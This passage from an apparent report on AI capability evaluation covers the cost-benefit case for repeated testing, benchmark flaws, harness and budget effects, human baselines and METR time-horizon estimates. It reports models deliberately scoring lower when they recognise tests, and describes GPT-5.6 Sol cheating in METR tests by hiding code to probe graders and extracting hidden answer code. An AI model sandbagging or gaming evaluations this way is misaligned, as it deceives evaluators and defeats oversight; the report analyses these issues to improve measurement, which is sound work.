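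The system may also distort the measurement. According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a model that recognises a test could deliberately score lower on dangerous tasks, whether or not someone has instructed it to. A low score would then be weak evidence of low ability, and only high scores would be reasonably reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

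As systems become more capable, their mistakes do more harm and people have less time to correct them. An agent that takes one action per second takes 3,600 actions between hourly checks. Suspending a coding agent does not remove its code from products that customers already own. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

The case for repeated assessment does not depend on superhuman AI being likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not assume that anyone will build AGI, and it points out that more limited systems can be hard to control if they are widely deployed or connected to important decisions. Testing for superhuman ability is worth the effort if that ability is plausible enough and missing it would be harmful enough.

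### What an assessment is worth

A simple rule is that an assessment pays when

p × d × L > c

In this rule, p is the chance that a dangerous ability has appeared since the last assessment, d is the chance that the test finds it and someone acts in time, L is the loss avoided, and c is the cost of the assessment.

The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an assessment costs $2 million, the possible loss is $1 billion, and p is 2%. Suppose also that the test would find the ability 80% of the time and people would act on half of those findings, so d is 40%. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.4 × $1 billion, or $8 million, which is four times the cost of the assessment.

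With these figures, the assessment breaks even when p is 0.5%, so it is worth paying for even if someone thinks the chance of a dangerous ability is only 1%. Right after an assessment, p is close to zero, so repeating it the next day would be a waste. The chance then grows as developers train new models and users build better harnesses.

By the same rule, a bad test is not worth buying even when the danger is enormous. If d is zero, the expected saving is zero whether L is a billion dollars or a trillion. If d is 0.01%, the test in the example saves an expected $2,000. Assuming a loss of more than $1 trillion would justify the test on paper, but nobody can tell a d of 0.01% from a d of zero, so in practice the test is worthless. The money should go into improving the test or making sure that somebody responds to it.

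If the test also flags 5% of harmless systems, then 1,000 assessments would flag 16 dangerous systems and 49 harmless ones. About three quarters of the warnings would be false alarms, which would give people an excuse to ignore the next one. According to *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), one barrier to effective testing is that people under a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their effort justifying the dismissal.

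Their mathematical model also shows how d can fall when assessors keep using old tests. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10, and evaluators want to detect when a system crosses a threshold at 5. In one scenario, the detection rate was modest but constant across the scale, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether was just under 10%. That chance rose to 40% when detection became much weaker above level 6, as might happen if evaluators could not afford to design new tests. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration too, but the comparison shows that repeating an assessment has to include replacing tests that the systems have outgrown.

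### The evidence dilemma

Governments have a harder version of this problem, because their rules have to last for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that are useless or even harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel uses the same term and puts more weight on delay: by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decision. (Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so the agreement is not entirely independent.)

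Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. Some governments decide whether a model needs extra scrutiny according to how much computation was used to train it, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Training computation was a reasonable proxy while most progress came from larger training runs. It works less well now that developers can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which the training total does not include.

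Waiting can be just as bad. The UN panel cites a study in which leading systems could complete certain software tasks of a length that doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued for the three years a law took to pass through a parliament, the systems could complete tasks 35 to 500 times as long before the law took effect.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). This advice suits some measures better than others. Requiring developers to report test results and incidents is fairly cheap, easy to reverse, and produces evidence for later decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends reporting of this kind. A government can require reporting early and make more expensive measures conditional on what the assessments find.

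The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its suggested responses include building harder tests and tracking AI systems after they are released, but it says that few organisations have invested enough to build those tests. Repeated testing helps more with some harms than with others. It can show within weeks that a model has learned to attack software, but no test will show that quickly how the model will affect employment over ten years.

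### Objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", think society has more time than this argument suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, explains their distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Sarma and colleagues list things that slow diffusion, including regulatory approval, liability and the work of reorganising a company. Electricity, for example, took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity.

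Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden economic change. It is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A single group of attackers can use a model whether or not businesses have adopted it, and a developer can use one in its own research long before customers see it. *ai is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

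Repeated assessment still makes sense on the slow view. Narayanan recommends making society more resilient, which requires finding out which defences need strengthening. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also questions how reliable people's evidence can be if one product update changes their view of where AI is going. A long series of comparable results would make such overreactions less likely.

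Others worry that tests create false assurance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when this worry is justified. If an assessor initially thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, and 520 test prompts produce no harmful answers, the assessor should lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would lower that chance only to 44%, so the assessor would learn very little. If the higher rate were below about one in 70,000 and the lower rate half that, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers would not halve the odds of the higher rate.

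Adding more prompts is therefore the wrong way to test for rare catastrophes. Kaur shows that a skilled attempt to draw out harmful behaviour can provide far more evidence, if such attempts usually succeed against dangerous models and usually fail against safe ones. If they succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attempt that is equally likely to succeed against both kinds of model provides no evidence either way.

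Neglected benchmarks add to false assurance. The safety-benchmark developers who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) did not maintain such benchmarks or use them to evaluate deployed systems. The objection holds for tests like these and for any clean result published without the harm rate that the test could have detected, but not for a result published with that rate and an expiry date.

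Spending the money on safeguards instead would sometimes do more good. In the earlier example, a safeguard that cost $1 million and completely prevented the loss would be worth buying without any test, because it would save an expected $20 million. If it cost $30 million, buying it for every system would lose $10 million on average. Testing first, and buying the safeguard only when people act on a warning, would cost about $3 million, including the false alarms, and save $8 million. Assessment is most useful when precautions are too expensive to take everywhere. On the choice of test, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that if two evaluations are about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary.

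The last objection is that assessment changes nothing if the assessors have no power. This is correct, because d in the formula is zero when nobody acts. Publishing a result may still influence customers or another government, but an organisation that pays for assessments should decide beforehand what each result will lead to. The coding agent with the three-month safety claim is one example. If its model version, harness or permissions change, it can still propose code but cannot merge it into the product until evaluators have rerun the tests. The restriction applies automatically, so nobody has to persuade a manager to stop the agent.

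## Choosing tests and checking what a score shows

An assessor makes five choices before there is any score to report: which ability to test, which tasks will stand for it, which people to compare the system with, what harness and budget to give it, and how to mark the results. Any of these can change the score while the model stays the same. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the relationship roughly as

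score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the ability the assessor wants to measure, p is the harness and instructions, r is the budget, j is the scoring procedure and ε is random error. The function h represents the benchmark and can change with each new version. Readers of a published result usually want to know θ but see only the score.

### The ability in question

Tasks grouped under the same ability often differ greatly in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer. A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task in this set takes a person about 1.6 hours, and the same model completed 20.6% of the set. Both benchmarks test "computer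 use", so someone who had seen only the older one could easily think that computer use was nearly solved.

Hacking tests have the same problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short exercises that each test one hacking skill. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. AISI also built a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

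It helps to start with the decision that depends on the test, and to describe the ability in enough detail that people could argue about whether a given task falls under it. "Can use a computer" is too vague. "Can file a correct expense claim from raw receipts without help" is much better, because an office manager can tell whether it matters and a tester can tell what to build. Costa also recommends testing an ability in more than one way. If two tests of supposedly the same ability disagree as much as the two OSWorld benchmarks do, the description is too broad.

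### The tasks that stand for it

Benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample of real work. Companies seldom publish their complete workflows, so a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, drawing on tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own work experience. The team also removed some tasks because it could not define the acceptable answers tightly enough. These decisions were sensible, but they mean that 20.6% is a share of these 108 tasks and not a sound estimate of how much office work the model can do.

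A published score may also cover only part of a benchmark. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives results for the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that run offline, using the August version, while XLANG Lab ran all 108 tasks in the June version. The two sets of results therefore come from different tests, although both are called OSWorld 2.0. In the *RSIAgent* results, one task failed to set up properly and counts as a zero, which lowers the score by up to 1.2 percentage points.

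Many tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source program and asks for a fix, which hidden tests then check. Three engineers had checked every problem before it went into the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers each reviewed 138 of the 500 problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These 138 were chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. For one problem, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the bug report never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another bug report describes one fault, while the tests check for fixes to three.

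The flawed problems make up 59.4% of those OpenAI audited, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Progress had already slowed by the time the best model reached 80.9%. The 362 problems outside the audit could have the opposite fault, with tests so lenient that wrong fixes pass. The audit would not have found this, because it looked only at problems that a model had trouble with.

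OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. At that rate, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. It might do this by guessing what the tests require, by remembering the original fix, or because the tests are lax. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks.

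The errors that Epoch AI found in FrontierMath seem mostly to have lowered scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch's announcements, reports that correcting the errors raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key penalises every model that finds the right answer. A benchmark with many errors may still rank models fairly well, even when it is a poor measure of how good each one is.

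Tests of agents that use a computer can go wrong in further ways. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Their paper, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reports that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In 7 others, the task itself was broken. For example, one task asked for the computer's battery level on a simulated machine that had no battery data. If the same error rate applied to a system that scored 60% on 100 tasks, about 6 of its 40 failures would be mistakes, and its score should be about 66%. However, the study checked only failures, so some of the passes may be mistakes too.

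On a faulty benchmark, scores often stall below 100%, or good models all fail the same few tasks. The most direct check is to read a sample of both the failures and the passes. An assessor will learn a good deal from even 50 transcripts.

### The people compared

ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, has at least two possible human baselines. Epoch AI gives an average human score of 60%. But at least two people solved each task, so humans as a group could be said to score 100%. A model that scores 80% is therefore above human level by the first baseline and well below it by the second.

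These figures are consistent. According to ARC Prize, about 9 or 10 people tried each task. If ten people each had an independent 60% chance of solving a task, at least two of them would succeed 99.8% of the time. So a group of ordinary solvers can score 100% together even if none of them comes close alone.

The designers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, so the 100% was guaranteed in advance. Some of those tasks may still be very hard for most people. If only one person in five can solve a task, there is about a 62% chance that at least two of ten people will solve it, which would get it into the benchmark.

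Even the average depends on how it is calculated. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 407 participants solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted, including some that the designers later dropped. On the puzzles that remained, they solved 66% of all attempts, or 75% when each puzzle counts equally. Participants had 90 minutes and received a fixed fee plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have skipped the hard ones, so the average partly measures how long people were willing to spend on a puzzle.

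A baseline that counts a task as solved if anyone in a group solves it rises with the size of the group. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the first ARC puzzles, reported that for 98.8% of the tasks, at least one of about ten people found the solution, and that this share would probably be higher with 1,000 people per puzzle. This kind of baseline is good evidence that a task is possible. To find out whether a system could replace an ordinary worker, an assessor needs the average score or, better, the distribution of individual scores.

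The successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who gave up don't count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 10 out of 10 people finished one game, but only 6 out of 12 finished another. OpenAI has estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score about 48%. So here too, "human-level" could mean a score of about 48% or 100%.

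According to Costa, a sound human baseline requires testers to describe the participants and their expertise, give them the same tools and time as the system, measure more than once, report the uncertainty and explain whom they excluded. Few testers will meet all of these conditions. Describing the participants is probably the most useful one to insist on, because without it nobody can tell whether a result concerns experts or laypeople.

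### The harness and the budget

On the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the model had ARC-AGI-3 scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model the same way. It lets the model carry written notes from one move to the next but discards the model's private reasoning after each move. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning and summarizes the record of the game when that record gets too long. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

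| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, the model did far better than it did at maximum effort without them. It was also cheaper, at about $23,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000. (Under the standard harness, no effort beat low effort by a wide margin, which is strange and a reason not to read much into the difference between neighbouring rows.)

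The right score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize regards deciding what to write down as part of the ability being tested, and thinks a truly general AI should manage with the standard harness. It also wants to compare companies fairly, which requires using the same harness for all of them. But people who use Astra will normally have OpenAI's features switched on, so 99.9% is the better guide to what they will get. It is also more relevant to a safety decision, since an attacker would use the better harness too.

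Comparing scores across harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a huge improvement.

Buyers also need to know the budget behind a score. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 20.6% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and completed 13.0%. A firm with a fixed budget might do better with GPT-5.5, at least on the easier tasks.

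### The scoring rule

Most long tasks have many parts, so the assessor has to decide whether an unfinished task earns anything. OSWorld 2.0 has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task and reports two scores. If sᵢ is the share of the marks that the system earns on task i, and there are N tasks, then

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

partial credit = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

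Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% for full completion and 54.8% for partial credit in the same runs, so on the tasks it failed to finish, it earned about 43% of the marks on average.

The choice of scoring rule can change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher when models got partial credit for progress, at 49.5% versus 48.9%.

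Full completion is the right measure when a single error makes the work worthless, as a wrong account number does to an expense claim. Partial credit is better when a person will finish the work, and it can matter a great deal for dangerous abilities. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts at The Last Ones. Even the attempts that count as failures would be very useful to a skilled attacker who could do the remaining steps alone.

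Whatever the rule, the program that applies it checks only what somebody thought to check. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, an agent can get full marks for a driving route. XLANG Lab had people, coding agents and the tested models look for such loopholes, and for correct answers that the checker would reject.

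### Why a score is a lower bound

A fair score is a lower bound on a system's capability, because there may always be a better set-up that nobody has tried. If a system completes a task without cheating, it can do the task, but if it fails, we know only that it failed with that particular harness, budget and instructions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reports that it looked at the model's attempts and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the score on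 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in its own model scoring well, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra, so the explanation is probably right.

A test can also understate a system's ability if it leaves out a tool or permission the system could use. When XLANG Lab let Claude Opus 4.7 take several actions at once instead of one at a time, the model completed 18.2% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks instead of 13.9%. The difference is only about five of the 108 tasks, so some of it may be luck.

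An assessor can check whether the budget was too small by running the test at several budgets. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so more steps would probably not have helped, though a better harness might have. AISI similarly plots the number of attack steps a model completes against the amount of text it processes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the assessor should report it as "at least" that much.

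The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a model can also score low because it can tell the test from real use and behaves differently during the test.

When a model fails a test, "the model cannot do this" is nearly always too strong a conclusion. A test can support a narrower claim, such as "We spent two weeks and $50,000 trying to get the model to do this, and failed." Readers can then judge whether that effort was enough.

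### What can inflate a score

A score is not a lower bound on a system's ability if the system got its marks without having that ability. This happens mainly when the system was trained on the answers or cheated.

SWE-bench problems come from public code, which AI developers also use to train models. OpenAI used one model to test what three others had memorized of the benchmark. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce some of the official fixes or problem descriptions word for word. For one problem, Gemini did this when given only the identification number. The questioning model had the answers and up to 15 turns to elicit them, so OpenAI also checked that its questions had not revealed too much.

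A model that passes a test nobody could fairly pass has probably seen the answer. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One could only be solved with a parameter named `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't require. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the program had introduced a parameter with that name.

Keeping the problems secret is only a partial safeguard. The organisers of the first ARC competitions used the same 100 private tasks four times and gave out about 10,000 scores. Each score revealed a tiny amount about the tasks, and Chollet and colleagues worried that competitors had gradually tuned their programs to those tasks. Agents with web access can also look up answers during the test. The best check is to write new problems of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls.

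Cheating is harder to deal with because it happens during the test. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions to learn about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

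METR then had to decide how to count these attempts, and the decision determined the result:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

Each treatment rests on an assumption about what Sol would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, which underrates the model if it took a shortcut on tasks it could have solved anyway. Counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded, which is hard to believe of a model that went looking for the answer. Leaving the attempts out biases the result if the model cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest, because those tasks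 are then excluded. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, whether Sol needed them would depend entirely on which row of the table the developer used.

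METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The 11.3-hour figure is still the most sensible one to compare with METR's earlier results, because METR scored earlier models by the same rule. Reading it as "probably at least 11 hours" is safer than treating it as an estimate of what the model can do.

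All of this applies only to the cheating that METR detected. Attempts with undetected cheating counted as successes under all three rules. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how the instructions are worded, so a tester who finds a lot of it should try stating the rules more clearly before running the test again.

### What ten attempts can show

Long tests are expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. In AISI's testing, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with this result.

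AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps considerably with the earlier one. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, chance alone would split the nine at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The change from 3 to 6 successes is therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. It probably is better, because it also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. A tester would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

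Zero is the result people most often misread. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 26%. So a model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a success rate as high as 26%, and at that rate an attacker would need about four attempts on average to succeed. In general, n failures in n attempts rule out success rates above roughly 3/n. The same limit applies when checking the tests themselves. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on one of their five benchmarks, but the true error rate there could still be as high as about 12%.

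These intervals allow only for luck from one attempt to the next. Ten attempts at one simulated network, or even a thousand, give no information about how the results would vary on a different network. Testers with a limited budget often learn more from a few attempts at each of several tasks than from many attempts at one.

### Reading a published score

Anyone who has to rely on a published score can ask:

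1. Which version of the model, which version of the benchmark, and how many of its tasks?
2. What does a typical task involve, and how long would it take a person?
3. Has anyone checked the tasks for faults? If so, is the score higher than the share of sound tasks?
4. Who were the people in the human baseline, and is it their average or what at least one or two of them could do?
5. What harness, tools and budget did the model have, and was the score still rising at the largest budget?
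6. Did unfinished tasks earn partial credit?
7. How did the testers look for memorised answers and cheating, and how did they count what they found?
8. How many attempts were there, and how wide is the interval?

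## Tracking ability over time

A benchmark usually covers only a few years of progress. Nearly every model from 2022 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough to separate today's best models, and many of the tests that separated the models of 2022 are now saturated. A chart of several benchmarks therefore shows a series of short curves that climb and then flatten, not whether progress over the whole period was steady.

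Averaging scores across tests can make a better model look worse. Suppose a model scores 90% on the only test in use, and its successor scores 97% on that test and 20% on a new, harder one. The successor is clearly better, but its average is 58.5%. A percentage point also represents different amounts of progress on different tests, so nobody can say whether going from 5% to 15% on a mathematics benchmark is more progress than going from 85% to 95% on a coding one.

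There are two main remedies. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, a measure that doesn't depend on AI. Epoch AI works out how hard benchmarks are relative to each other by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why task length is a useful measure. AI agents often seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. METR also found that the time human experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

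METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can mark the result of each task. A long task has to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complicated system where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

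METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, METR takes the geometric mean, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. An ordinary average would be 2.3 hours, because a slow person affects it more. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

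Next, METR chooses a harness for the model using a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model had a large enough budget. All this takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the human times and success rates for all the tasks. The curve is S-shaped, falling from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

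The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. It is often misread as the time an agent can work unattended, but agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

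### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

In symbols, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(H/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, P(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, H is the 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is the number of doublings between t and H, so lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds as lengthening it from four hours to eight.

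On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These two points fix the curve. The ratio of 289 to 27 is 10.7, or about 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β × 3.42 must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386, and β is about 0.41. The curve then gives a prediction for any task length:

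| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The top row is hard to believe. It would mean that a model with an even chance at nearly five hours of programming could manage only seven seconds of it reliably. The figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve far from the points that produced it. If the 80% horizon had been 40 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would have come out at about 25 seconds. Toby Ord has suggested a different curve, in which an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, his curve would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes. (It would also put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, which is much too long for this model.)

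METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and it's hard to design short tasks and time people on them. Broken tasks would also matter much more, because if even 2% of the short tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% on them. Someone who needs 99% reliability should test the system on a few hundred examples of the actual job.

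According to The Decoder, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had yet recorded, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Whether the model was a large advance therefore depended on how much failure its user could tolerate.

### The series and its trend

In January 2026 METR released a revised version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks instead of 170. These are some of its estimates for successive models:

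| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

To turn such a series into a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes. That is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. METR's fit uses all the models that set a record, so it depends less on any one of them.

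A straight line on this kind of chart means exponential growth. METR's original paper compared an exponential trend with alternatives and found that it fitted much better than a linear one. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because growth hasn't slowed and there is no data to show where it would level off. Exponential growth therefore describes the past well, but the fit can't rule out a levelling-off later.

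### When the tasks ran out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026, it had few of the second kind. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates of how long the other 26 would take people.

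METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, so only five were clearly beyond it.

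The estimate was twice as long as the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which looked like a sudden acceleration. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval was too wide to tell whether the acceleration was real. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the method, wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

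A technical mistake made matters worse. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. With few failures to hold the curve down at the long end, a slightly flatter curve crosses 50% at a much longer task, so an error of this kind matters most for the strongest models. (The TH1.1 estimates in the table above date from before the correction, and METR's figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 from after it.)

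Claude Mythos Preview exceeded what the tasks could measure. When METR added the model in May, it reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's 80% horizon of about four hours, which Naam quotes, is well within the tasks' range and probably more trustworthy. METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol was even less usable, because it depended on how the testers counted cheating.

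In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. By March she thought this was far too low, partly because of the 14 long tasks and partly because agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. These projects were unusually well specified, but a model whose true limit was 12 hours should not have come close to finishing them.

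### The November 2026 update

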